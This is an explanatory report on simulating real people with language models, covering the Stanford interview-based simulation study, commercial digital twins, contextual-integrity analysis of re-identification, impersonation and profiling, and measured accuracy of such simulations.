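# Simulating Real People with Language Models: Re-identification, Impersonation and Profiling

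## What it means to simulate a real person

A simulation of a person is the output of a language model instructed to respond as a specific real person would. That person is called the target. Social scientists use simulations to try out surveys and experiments, companies use them to test products and messages, and anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it to simulate a friend or a politician. Some targets have been interviewed and have signed a consent form, while others don't know that the simulation exists. Whether a simulation harms its target depends largely on where its statements come from and how people use them.

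In the summer of 2024, a team led from Stanford University paid 1,052 American adults to talk about their lives for about two hours each. An AI voice program conducted the interviews, following a script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study, and adding follow-up questions. The script begins with the participant's life story and moves on to family, work, arrests, voting, health and religion. The team then gave each transcript to a language model with an instruction that begins "You are simulating a specific real survey respondent", and asked how the participant would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). They didn't score questions that the interview script already contained in nearly the same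 words, so for a question on the death penalty, the model had to work from whatever else the participant had talked about. The participants had also filled in the survey themselves, and simulations based on interviews matched their answers more closely than simulations based on only a few demographic facts.

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Its developers run it over a large body of writing, the training data, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The text that a user later enters, the prompt, affects the model's output on that occasion but does not change those numbers. The Stanford team put the whole transcript into a persona prompt, which is a prompt that specifies whom the model should imitate. A persona prompt can be as short as a name.

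If the material about a person is too long or too varied for one prompt, a search step can select the passages relevant to the question and insert only those, which is called retrieval. *The Flight Simulator for Management*, a white paper from the American pharmacy and health company CVS Health, describes agents that work this way. Fine-tuning instead trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's internal numbers. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on the interviews and survey answers of some participants and tested it on others. The difference matters to anyone who later wants their information removed, because an operator can easily delete a transcript from a prompt, but a trained model has no single place from which to delete it.

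### The range of targets

Each Stanford simulation is based on one person, whose name the researchers replaced with a pseudonym. Many other simulations are based on a group. For comparison, Park and colleagues also ran a version with only five facts in the persona prompt, for example that the respondent is a conservative, a strong Republican, white, male and 50 years old. Many Americans fit that description, so it doesn't expose any of them.

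Narrower groups need more care because each added condition reduces the number of people who fit the description. With enough conditions, a description of a group becomes a description of one person, even if its writer didn't intend that. The CVS white paper gives the example of Spanish-speaking caregivers in Texas who have dropped out of a pharmacy's loyalty programme, and IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026) mentions people with weakened immune systems.

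Other simulations target a specific, named person. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), the first extended ethical analysis of the subject to distinguish the parties involved, discusses private people (a job interviewer, a first date, a popular tutor whose employer replaces him with a model when he is ill), public figures (the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, the singer Taylor Swift) and the dead. Someone might ask a simulated Mozart for the music he would have written after 35, or have a simulated Nora Joyce rewrite the letters to her husband that their grandson burned. Public figures have usually left so much text that a name in the prompt is enough for the model to produce facts about them. A private person's name produces few, so the operator has to supply the facts or the model will make them up. The dead cannot object to or correct what the operator supplies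 or the model invents.

### Mimetic models

McIlroy-Young and colleagues coined the term "mimetic model" for an algorithm that learns from a specific person's data in some domain, then predicts and simulates how that person would behave in new situations there. Such a model targets one individual rather than people in general. It is generative, meaning that it produces new behaviour, and interactive, meaning that it does so in response to other people or an unfamiliar setting. An e-mail in someone's style is therefore only an output of a mimetic model, which could go on to write many more e-mails to correspondents the target has never met.

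The paper refers to training because its working examples were systems such as chess engines trained on one player's games. A persona prompt now gives a general-purpose model the same three properties without any training, which reduces the work from a machine-learning project to pasting in a text. A simulation of one real person, built from data about that person and kept for repeated use, is now usually called a digital twin.

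Simulating a real person involves four parties. The target is the person simulated, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor talks to it, competes with it or merely watches it. In the Stanford study, the researchers were both creator and operator, and the interactor was whoever read the answers. Someone who sets up a model of their own writing style to handle incoming mail is target, creator and operator, and their correspondents are the interactors. Consent is hardly an issue there, but disclosure to the correspondents is. Consent does become an issue when a stranger operates the model without the target's knowledge.

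McIlroy-Young and colleagues also use "fidelity" to mean how closely a model matches its target's behaviour, and point out that higher fidelity can make a mistake more damaging. People dismiss an odd remark from a crude caricature, but they are more likely to hold the same remark against the target when everything else the model produced was right.

Two older technologies resemble mimetic models. A recommender system, such as one that suggests films on a streaming service, also models an individual, but it predicts what the person will like and does not act in their place. A deepfake portrays a real person doing things they never did, usually in a video, but its maker fixes the content beforehand, so it cannot respond to questions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues treat both contrasts as matters of degree. A mimetic model could write a deepfake's lines, and a deepfake that could hold a conversation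 would be a kind of mimetic model.

### Where a simulation's statements come from

Suppose an operator interviews a school bus driver, Dennis Orrell (an invented person), and later asks a simulation of Orrell how he would vote on a county tax to keep the local hospital open. The reply has four sentences, each with a different origin.

| Sentence in the reply | Origin | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
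| "I've driven a school bus in this county for nineteen years." | Supplied | Orrell said so in the interview, and the transcript is in the prompt. |
| "After the flood I told the paper that the commissioners had left us to fend for ourselves." | Recalled | He never mentioned it to the interviewer. The newspaper article was in the training data. |
| "I'd vote against the tax, because I don't trust them with the money." | Inferred | The model reasoned from the newspaper quotation and from his grumbling about county spending in the interview. He has told nobody his view of the tax. |
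| "My sister feels the same way, and she works at that hospital." | Invented | Orrell has no sister. |

The differences don't show in the wording, because all four sentences are written in the same voice and with the same confidence. A reader who knows that the first is true also has some reason to believe the last.

The origins also don't show which sentences are true. Orrell may have exaggerated his years of service to the interviewer, and the newspaper may have misquoted him. The inference about the tax is based on evidence but could still be wrong, because he might care more about the hospital than about his quarrel with the commissioners. The origin does determine where to look for a remedy. If the operator deletes the transcript, the sentence about the bus loses its source, but the newspaper quotation can reappear the next time anyone types his name. The sentence about the tax is even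 harder to remedy, because it attributes to him a political position that no document contains and no deletion request would cover. The complaint about the sister concerns falsehood rather than privacy.

Much of what a simulation produces is inference at best. Park and colleagues had a model check the full transcripts of 200 participants against 150 survey questions. On average, participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5 percent of the questions, and for about another 31 percent it could be inferred with reasonable confidence from something they had said. Some of these inferences are close to deduction. A person who has "been on disability for about 17 years" presumably has no supervisor at work. Others are much looser, such as inferring a participant's view on the death penalty from their remark that they are "very liberal or progressive". Participants had stated the answer outright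 for 32 percent of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 2 percent of those about political attitudes and votes, which are more sensitive.

The interview gave no clear basis for answering the remaining questions, nearly 59 percent of the total. The response format required answers to these too, so the model presumably relied on general patterns among similar people, or guessed. Claude Opus 5.5 did both the simulating and the checking, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

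Invented words can be permanently attributed to a real person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal. His obituaries credited him with the advice "Follow the money", a line that the screenwriter William Goldman had written for the character based on him. This happened without a language model, because the portrayal was convincing enough for journalists to forget that it was a portrayal.

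### Re-identification, impersonation and profiling

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the interview study, warns of risks to privacy and reputation from agents that hold sensitive data and can mimic a person. These risks involve three problems, each of which can occur without the other two.

Re-identification means linking data without a name to the person it describes. One Stanford participant told the interviewer about growing up in a town with more cows than people, an untreated head injury at primary school, and becoming part-owner of a business that had once employed them. The researchers blanked out places, ages and job titles before printing the passage. If they had removed only the name, an old classmate might have recognised the speaker at once, without impersonating anyone or predicting anything. The researchers acknowledged in the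 consent form that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging". A simulation built on such a transcript can reveal the same details in its answers.

Impersonation means passing off a simulation's words as the target's own. A fraudster who imitates a finance director by e-mail already knows whom he is copying, so he has no one to re-identify. He also needs no insight into the director's character, only a tone convincing enough to get an invoice paid. An honest label would remove the deception, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues wrote their analysis largely to show how many problems remain when everyone knows they are dealing with a model.

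One of those problems is profiling, the automated evaluation or prediction of a person's traits, views or behaviour. An employer might ask a simulation of a named applicant whether she would join a union. The employer knows who she is and that the answer comes from a machine, but may still reject her because of it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues observe that any model able to generate a person's behaviour can also predict it, because the operator only has to set up the situation and watch. A simulation built for entertainment or training can therefore also be used for profiling.

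Any one of the three can also make another easier. Someone who re-identifies a transcript has the material for a detailed profile, which in turn makes for a better impersonation.

### Commercial use

Digital twins are already a business. Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, who worked on the Stanford study, founded Simile with Lainie Yallen. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a reprint of a New York Times report, Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. Its clients include the consultancy Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront, and it charges more for panels with more simulated people. According to Simile's *The Simulation Company*, customers also use its agents to rehearse earnings calls and model the outcome of lawsuits. The Next Web's *To find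 out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026) reports that the company eventually wants to model all eight billion people on earth.

The best-documented customer is CVS. CVS Health (2026) says its "agentic twins" are based on 2.9 million consented responses from more than 400,000 participants, and stresses that they reflect specific people, not averages. In one use, staff asked simulated patients why they had stopped taking their medicine, and the replies pointed to confusing instructions, worry about the timing of refills and bad experiences with the service. The white paper recommends twins for such subjects because asking real patients about lapses that involve shame or fear raises ethical difficulties. But a question too sensitive to ask a patient may still be harmful when put to a model of that patient. Participants agreed to the use of their own answers, but may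 not have foreseen the answers their twins would give. The questioning can also continue indefinitely. Sri Narasimhan, who runs customer insights at CVS, told Fierce Healthcare (*A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'*) that a traditional researcher reaches a person once or twice, whereas "I now have you with us the whole time".

The CVS white paper credits the 2024 interviews to Simile, but Park and colleagues state that Stanford holds all the data, that the participants' consent restricts it to academic research, and that nobody has used the interviews commercially. By their account, Simile received the method from Stanford but not the data. They also declare their stakes in the company and note that they designed the study and collected its data before Simile existed.

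So far, the evidence that commercial twins are accurate consists mostly of the companies' own claims. Simile claims accuracy between 85 and 99 percent, depending on the scenario and the population, and CVS claims 85 to 95 percent against traditional studies. Neither range measures how often a given twin matches its own target, which is what matters to the person being simulated. The polling firm Gallup is running its own tests of Simile's method on agents built from interviews with about 1,000 of its panel members. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report early results good enough to continue, mainly for questions close to the interview topics, and rule out using simulated answers in Gallup's published population estimates. Its competitor YouGov has begun selling individual-level twins of its own panel members, and asks the real members to verify what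 their twins produce.

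## Contextual integrity as a test of whether information flows appropriately

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that says information about a person should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. It suits digital twins because the people they simulate have often disclosed the underlying facts willingly. For example, a patient who answers a pharmacy's survey may still object to what the pharmacy later asks her twin.

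The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, for example by street cameras or supermarket loyalty cards. Older theories had trouble with such cases because the people under surveillance were in plain view. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divides society into spheres, each with its own rules about who should get what. Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) explains the two kinds of norm in this first version. Norms of appropriateness concern which information is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution concern where it may go from there. Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context* gives the first full account, and her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) restates it and applies it to machine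 learning.

### The five parameters

In the later version, a norm specifies five things about a flow of information: whom the information is about (the subject), who sends it (the sender), who receives it (the recipient), its type, and the condition under which it flows, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. When a patient describes her symptoms to a doctor in confidence, she is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. Other transmission principles include consent, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity.

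Changing a single parameter can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example that many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor but would object to the records being sold to a marketing company. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras remove reciprocity, because passers-by can see each other but people on camera can't see who is watching. She is responding to defenders of the cameras, who argue that any passer-by could have seen the people on film.

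Two older accounts define privacy as secrecy or as control. If privacy is secrecy, every disclosure reduces it, and people must trade it against safety or convenience. Nissenbaum disagrees, because tenants show landlords their finances and taxpayers report their earnings without losing any privacy when those flows are appropriate. If privacy is control, a flow is acceptable once the subject has been notified and has agreed. For Nissenbaum, consent is only one possible transmission principle. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, people were angry about the missing consent, but also about who had received the data and that the purpose was to manipulate voters. Both older accounts soon stop being useful for judging simulations, because after an interview the target has no secret left to protect from the interviewer, and once he has signed a consent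 form, the control account provides no grounds for further objection.

### The two steps of an evaluation

An evaluator first specifies the five parameters of the flow and checks whether it departs from the norms that already govern the setting. A departure is only a provisional violation, because many new flows are beneficial. The evaluator then asks whose interests the flow helps or harms, how it affects values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

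The theory differs from an ordinary weighing of interests because it appeals to purposes. Patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and that of others. Confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of medicine as well as the patient's interests. The same purposes can justify overriding a patient's wishes, for instance when a doctor reports an infectious disease to health officials.

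Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, expressed parts of the theory in temporal logic, which can state conditions on past and future events. Their norms either allow or forbid a flow, and they used them to capture privacy rules in American law. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, extended the work with a more expressive logic. One of their examples is a simplified rule for health records, given here with shortened names:

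```
For all a, b, m, q, i, t:

send(a, b, m, t) ∧ about(m, q, i)  ⊃

      ¬ health(i)
   ∨  ( doctor(b, q, t) ∧ purpose(m, treatment) )
   ∨  ∃ t′ < t : consents(q, a, b, i, t′)
```

Suppose that *a* sends *b* a message *m* at time *t*, and that the message carries information of type *i* about a person *q*. The formula then requires at least one of three conditions: the information doesn't concern health, *b* is *q*'s doctor and the purpose is treatment, or *q* consented at an earlier time *t′*. A similar formula would cover an interview, with "researcher" in place of "doctor" and "academic research" in place of "treatment".

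Software can check much of this against records of who sent what and when, but Datta and colleagues leave purpose to a human auditor. That limits how far anyone could automate the test for simulations, because a researcher and a marketer may put the same transcript into the same model and differ only in purpose.

### One interview, two flows

Suppose that Dennis Orrell, the invented bus driver, gave his interview to university researchers who promised to keep it confidential and use it only for academic research. A market-research company later buys the transcript and uses it to build a twin of him. The company asks the twin how Orrell would vote on the hospital tax, on behalf of a client campaigning against the tax.

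| Parameter | The interview | The twin |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Orrell, as a research participant | Orrell, as a voter |
| Sender | Orrell | The researchers, who sell the transcript; then the company, which passes on the twin's answer |
| Recipient | The researchers | The company; then its client |
| Information type | What he chose to tell them about his life and opinions | The same account, plus a predicted vote |
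| Transmission principle | Consent and confidentiality, for academic research | Sale, without his knowledge |

Every parameter has changed except the subject's identity, and his role has changed too. Selling the transcript breaches the norms of research even before the twin produces any text, so objecting to the sale doesn't require a theory of simulation.

The case is harder if Orrell gave the interview to the company itself and agreed to commercial use, because he then accepted both the recipient and the terms. But he talked about his bus route and county spending, and the company now has an estimate of his vote. The objection then rests only on the fact that the type of information has changed. In the Stanford interview study, by contrast, participants had answered the survey themselves, so a correct prediction told the researchers little beyond what participants had already agreed to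 share.

### Whether a predicted answer is a flow of information

The argument that simulation breaches contextual integrity has four premises:

1. A flow of information about a person is a breach, at least at first sight, if it departs from the norms of the relevant context.
2. Norms limit who may learn what about the target.
3. When an operator questions a simulation, information about the target flows to the operator.
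4. That flow is outside what the norms allow.

It follows that questioning the simulation is a prima facie breach. Premise 1 is the theory itself, few people would deny premise 2, and premise 4 depends on the case. Premise 3 is contested because the target never gave the answer. A company that questions its own twin of the target can reply that it received nothing from anyone and only drew a conclusion from data it already held, as people do whenever they think about each other.

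Nissenbaum discusses this defence at length, though with older technology in mind. The retailer Target analysed purchase records to identify pregnant customers, who may have accepted that the shop knew what they bought but not that it knew they were pregnant. Similarly, if the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, those norms still apply when Facebook infers it from the user's friendships. Nissenbaum argues that the validity of an inference doesn't settle whether the resulting flow is appropriate. She doesn't conclude that the norms for pregnancy automatically extend to every purchase of vitamins, or the reverse.

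This reply works well for a true prediction that someone passes on. If the company tells its client that Orrell will vote against the tax, and he will, the client has learned how he intends to vote. It makes little difference to Orrell that the company calculated this. The reply is weaker when the company keeps the prediction to itself. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another, and it is hard to name a sender in this case. She increasingly thinks the theory may need a sixth parameter for how information is used, which would cover this case directly. Without it, critics can fairly say that she has shown why such inferences are objectionable but not quite that they are flows.

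A true prediction can also reveal almost nothing about the target. If the model would have given the same answer for any rural man of Orrell's age, the client has learned something about rural men and applied it to him. One can test for this by substituting a transcript from someone else in the same group and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the operator is stereotyping the target, which may still be unfair, but no private fact about him has been revealed.

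False predictions are harder for the theory to handle. If Orrell actually supports the tax, the client hasn't found out how he will vote, and the natural complaint is that the company has misrepresented him. There are still two reasons to apply the same norms. First, colleagues who spread a rumour about someone's illness break a workplace norm whether or not the person is ill. Second, if only true predictions counted, Orrell would have to reveal his real vote to establish that the company had violated his privacy. Nissenbaum's discussion of marketing categories suggests the same conclusion. Data brokers invented the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated rural people with little money. No such group existed before the brokers named it, but she sees no sharp difference from a category such as heart disease, since companies use both to decide how to treat people. Her example concerns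 made-up categories, however, not false statements. Extending it to wrong predictions requires accepting that privacy norms can apply to a claim about a person even if the claim isn't information in the strict sense.

A simulation can violate contextual integrity even if it uses only posts that anyone could have read. Nissenbaum rejects public availability as a defence here for the same reason she does with street cameras. A company that records ten shopping trips learns things that ten people who each glimpse the cart on a different day don't. Someone who posts about fishing and football has accepted that strangers will read about those subjects, but not that a stranger will estimate his religion. Whether a simulation is appropriate also depends on the target's role. Voters expect to know how their representatives vote, and commentators routinely predict those votes from speeches, so simulating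 a senator's position on a bill stays close to existing norms in a way that simulating a private person's position doesn't.

Premise 3 is therefore strongest when the answer depends on something specific to the target and reaches someone other than the operator, and weakest when the answer is a generic guess that only the operator sees.

### Unsettled norms and existing practice

Critics of the theory doubt that the norms of a setting are clear enough to decide cases, and simulation illustrates the difficulty. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor may repeat, but only a few years to consider twins, which many targets have never heard of.

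According to Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, an information flow can conform to the norms, breach a norm, or be covered by no norm, which they call a lacuna. After finding either a breach or a lacuna, the evaluator considers interests, values and purposes. Nissenbaum concedes that it may be impossible to find the relevant norms for some new practices, but argues that they can still be evaluated without an older practice for comparison.

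In Orrell's case, the second step counts fairly clearly against the campaign's use of his twin. The campaign gains a way to target him without giving him any benefit. Secret ballots protect voters from pressure, which is easier to apply when a campaign can estimate each person's vote. People who expect their interviews to become commercial twins will also say less to interviewers, which harms research. The researchers' use of a twin to find badly worded survey questions is easier to justify on each point, particularly the last, because it helps the research Orrell agreed to take part in.

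The test is harder to apply when people disagree about the purposes of a context. Nissenbaum acknowledges that they often do, for example about whether medicine should put prevention before cure. The pharmacy twins from the previous section raise such a disagreement. Questioning twins about missed doses may serve the purpose of getting patients to take their medicine, but it undermines the purpose of preserving a relationship in which patients decide what to admit. The theory requires an evaluator to consider both purposes but provides no way to rank them.

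Another objection is that the theory favours existing practice, since it treats departures as suspect. Nissenbaum accepts that her approach is conservative. She favours established norms by default because they usually reflect a settled compromise between many interests, but the second step can overturn them. She also anticipates the reply that norms often persist because they suit the powerful, and hopes careful evaluation will expose such cases.

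The more serious worry for simulation is that norms may change. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, note that an analysis works from a snapshot of the norms. If companies build enough twins, people may come to expect them, and a flow that departs from today's norms could become established practice, which the theory presumes to be acceptable. An evaluator would then have to go on to the second step even though the first had found no problem. This is a reason to examine the practice while people still find it surprising.

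### Testing language models against contextual norms

Computer scientists use the theory to test language models. Some give a chatbot short descriptions of situations and check whether its responses reveal information inappropriately. Others test agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing e-mails or filling in forms, and check what they disclose in the process.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine such works and argue that most apply the theory inadequately. They checked each against four requirements drawn from Nissenbaum: that privacy means appropriate flow, that norms determine what is appropriate, that all five parameters describe the flow, and that a further evaluation tests whether the norms are legitimate. Eight of the nine failed the first requirement. The exception, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues (2024), tests whether an agent can identify the context and judge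 whether a flow is appropriate there.

The other eight replaced appropriate flow with something easier to measure. Some counted leaks of private or sensitive information. Others counted any disclosure that the task didn't require, or checked compliance with laws such as HIPAA, the American law on health records. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that laws and norms can differ. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. They also warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's response, so a result from one wording may not hold for another.

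They accept that the earlier work remains useful, and an agent that volunteers someone's diagnosis while booking a restaurant fails on any of these measures. For simulations, however, the substitutes are wrong more often. A filter for sensitive data would let through Orrell's complaints about county spending, which are used to predict his vote. A rule against disclosing more than the task requires would allow the predicted vote itself to be disclosed, because the task is to predict it. A check for legal compliance would find no problem wherever the law has no rule on inferred opinions.

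Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe no test in which a model simulates a real person. A model that correctly judges a story about a doctor and an employer might still answer as Orrell when an operator supplies his transcript, since the persona prompt doesn't include where the transcript came from. A suitable test would give the model the same interview several times, changing the operator and purpose, and record whether it still answered.

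### Other people in a message archive

Private conversations are a hard case because they have at least two authors. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used the lead author's message archive to build a system that imitated him in conversation. The archive covered 2013 to 2024 and held 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations with 2,949 other people. He had sent 38.9 percent of the messages. The other 265,000 or so came from friends, relatives, colleagues, people he had met through dating apps and others.

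He clearly consented, but his correspondents may not have. When a friend wrote to him about a divorce, the friend was the sender and subject, he was the recipient, and the transmission principle was something like the trust between friends. In the new flow, he is the sender, and the recipients are the company that hosts the model and, if a detail appears in a reply, whoever is chatting with the simulation. In this experiment, the people chatting with it were his friends and colleagues, who may know the people in the archive.

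To limit these risks, the researchers kept the raw messages on the lead author's own device, and nobody else on the team saw other people's data. The lead author removed names and filtered out sensitive conversations before uploading the rest to Google's servers. A person moderated the simulation's replies, and the team destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. These measures reduce the chance of exposure, but none of them involved getting the agreement of the other people whose words the system used to generate replies. For each reply, the system retrieved the 50 most relevant passages from the archive, which made up about four-fifths of the prompt.

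People already reread old messages before answering a friend, and sometimes show one to a spouse. The recipient has a legitimate copy of the message, and friends aren't expected to forget what they were told. One can therefore argue that a system that looks up the name of a restaurant a friend once recommended follows the norms for sharing information between friends, or nearly does.

The defence is weaker when the output concerns the people the archive's owner wrote to rather than the owner himself. The same data could be used to simulate the divorced friend without the friend's knowledge. Wellyanto and colleagues avoided this by not trying to learn or generalise about the other people. There would be little material on most correspondents anyway, since half of the conversations contained five messages or fewer. But the longest contained 10,004, and thousands of messages from one person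 are enough for a detailed persona prompt.

Access to such archives is no longer limited to research projects. On August 20, 2026, OpenAI added an Apple Messages plugin to its ChatGPT app for Mac computers. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), the plugin is available on all plans and lets two of the app's tools, ChatGPT Work and Codex, read and search a user's conversations and send messages on the user's behalf. Thurrott reports that it can also summarise conversations and draft replies. A user who installs the plugin gives the software access to messages that other people wrote.

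Wellyanto and colleagues mention that the strongest public objection to one commercial release of this kind was on behalf of the conversation partners, who had never agreed to the connection. Contextual integrity partly supports that objection, because the software company is a new recipient that the friend who wrote the message didn't choose. But phone networks and backup services also handle messages without the sender choosing them, and few people regard that as a betrayal. How the software uses the text matters more. Finding an address serves the conversation the friend took part in, unlike asking the software what she really thinks of her husband or how she would respond to a request for money.

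Asking 2,949 correspondents for permission is hardly practical, but a system can leave their words out. When users of the dating apps Tinder and Hinge download their data, the apps already export only the messages the user sent. A simulation built this way would be somewhat less faithful because it would lack the questions its target was answering.

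## How closely simulations match the people they model

A simulation reveals something about its target only if its answers fit that person better than they fit similar people. High accuracy alone doesn't show this, because most people give the same answer to many survey questions, and a program that knows nothing about a person can still be right more than half the time. Two large studies, the Stanford interview study and one from Columbia University, measured how much accuracy remains after subtracting what such a program would achieve. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they used different kinds of question.

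### The Stanford results

After the interview, the 1,052 participants in the Stanford study filled in the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test, and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the November 2026 version of the study, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict each participant's first set of answers from different kinds of material. When the material included a participant's survey answers, they left out the ones the model had to predict. They scored 150 questions, after dropping the 27 that overlapped with the interview, and counted a survey answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

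| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 89 |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 90 |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 91 |
| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% | 104 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 104 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 109 |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 113 |
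| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 119 |

When given a person's age, sex, race, party and ideology, the model got about two more answers in 150 right than it would have by giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview, it got 15 more right than that baseline, half the distance to the participant's own consistency. With the interview and survey answers together, it got 20 more right.

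The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the same questions, but that didn't replace information about the individual. When the researchers trained the same model with only the five demographic facts as input, it reached 62.2 percent.

These figures look lower than the 85 percent for which the study became known in 2024, when it used the older model GPT-4o. That number was the simulation's accuracy divided by the participant's own consistency over two weeks, so it was higher than the share of answers the simulation got right. On the 150 questions, the interview simulations score 83 percent by this measure with GPT-4o and 88 percent with Claude Opus 5.5. A simulation based on five demographic facts scores 77 percent, although it is barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The 2026 version instead reports plain accuracy alongside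 the participants' consistency.

The two-week repeat is a sensible benchmark because people don't answer a long survey the same way twice. They change their minds, misread a question or can't decide between two options. But it isn't a strict upper limit, because a simulation could predict a person's answers better than the person repeats them. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree 82 percent of the time, but a simulation that always gave her usual answer would match hers 90 percent of the time. None of the Stanford simulations did better than the repeat on the survey.

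### Personality and economic games

The personality test measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues used a correlation to check whether each simulation scored high and low on the same traits as its participant, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Simulations given demographic facts reached 0.73, those given the interview 0.83, and those given the interview and survey answers 0.86. When participants retook the test, the correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.95.

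A simulation can do fairly well on this measure by reproducing a typical personality. The demographic simulations missed participants' scores by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, which is no better than predicting the average for everyone. Adding the interview and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47, while the participants' own retest had an error of 0.30. A stricter measure is how well the simulations predict which participants score higher than others on a given trait. The interview simulations reached 0.56 on that measure, and the participants' retest reached 0.86.

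In the economic games, participants decided how much money to give away, entrust to a stranger or contribute to a common pool. Adding interview and survey answers didn't make the simulations more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average and those given the interview and survey answers by 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. In the trust game, participants sent 68 percent of their money and the simulations sent about half, as did a version of the model given no information about anyone. No participant had told the interviewer how they would play, and the transcripts gave the model a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. Simulating a particular person would therefore reveal very little about how generous they are with real money.

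### Distinguishing one person from another

Individuation is how much a simulation answers as its target would, rather than as the model would for anyone. To measure it, Park and colleagues ran a generic simulation, with no information about the person, for 200 participants. They compared the other simulations' answers with the generic ones and with the participants' own.

The demographic simulations agreed with the generic simulation on 75 percent of questions and with the actual person on 61 percent. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64 percent and with the person on 73 percent. When their answers differed from the generic simulation's, the demographic simulations matched the person 49 percent of the time, and those given the interview and survey answers matched 67 percent of the time.

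Doing more than describing the target's group is a harder test for a simulation, and it is the one that matters for contextual integrity. The Stanford team compared each rich simulation with a demographic simulation of the same participant. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the participant on 73 percent of questions and with the demographic simulation on 69 percent, a small but statistically reliable difference. Simulations given only the interview agreed slightly more with the demographic simulation (72 percent) than with the participant (69 percent). Even with a two-hour interview about someone's life, a simulation therefore resembles the group slightly more than the individual, partly because the demographic simulation is often correct. On questions where the interview-only and demographic simulations disagreed, the interview-only simulations matched the participant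 59 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the demographic ones.

### Retrieval and inference

Some of the individual signal is retrieval, in which the model finds an answer that the participant gave in passing. But participants stated only about one answer in ten in their interviews, and another three in ten could be inferred from what they said. For 67 of the 150 questions, no participant had stated the answer.

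To see how much each process contributes, Park and colleagues removed questions in two steps for 59 participants. Without the 30 questions whose answers were easiest to retrieve from the transcripts, the interview simulations still led the demographic ones by 9.5 points on the ratio measure. Removing another 30 whose answers were easiest to infer reduced the lead to 8 points. In a separate check on 200 participants, the interview simulations led by 5 points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. The researchers don't know what explains this remaining lead. Style of speech can't account for much of it, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews worked almost as well.

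One possibility is that many weak clues add up. A single remark about a credit union, a church or a long commute reveals little about a person's view of gun permits, but a dozen such remarks may reveal something. If so, an operator can't make a transcript safe by deleting the sentences that answer sensitive questions, because most of the material for inferring those answers would remain.

Interviews were best at predicting facts and behaviour, such as whether someone has a supervisor or voted in 2016, while other survey answers were better at predicting attitudes. On political attitudes and votes, agreement beyond chance (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect match) was 0.16 with five demographic facts, 0.28 with the interview, 0.36 with other survey answers and 0.41 with both. The participants' own retest scored 0.56. Survey answers therefore reveal more about someone's political views than a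 life-story interview does, though they may seem more harmless. The five demographic facts include party and ideology, so they carry some political information, but everyone with the same five facts gets the same prediction.

### The Columbia results

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, published in Science Advances in 2026. They used a public panel whose members had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences. To create a digital twin of each person, they put that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then invited the panel members back for 19 new studies, having registered what they would measure before seeing any results. The researchers compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether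 they would share an article or apply for a job.

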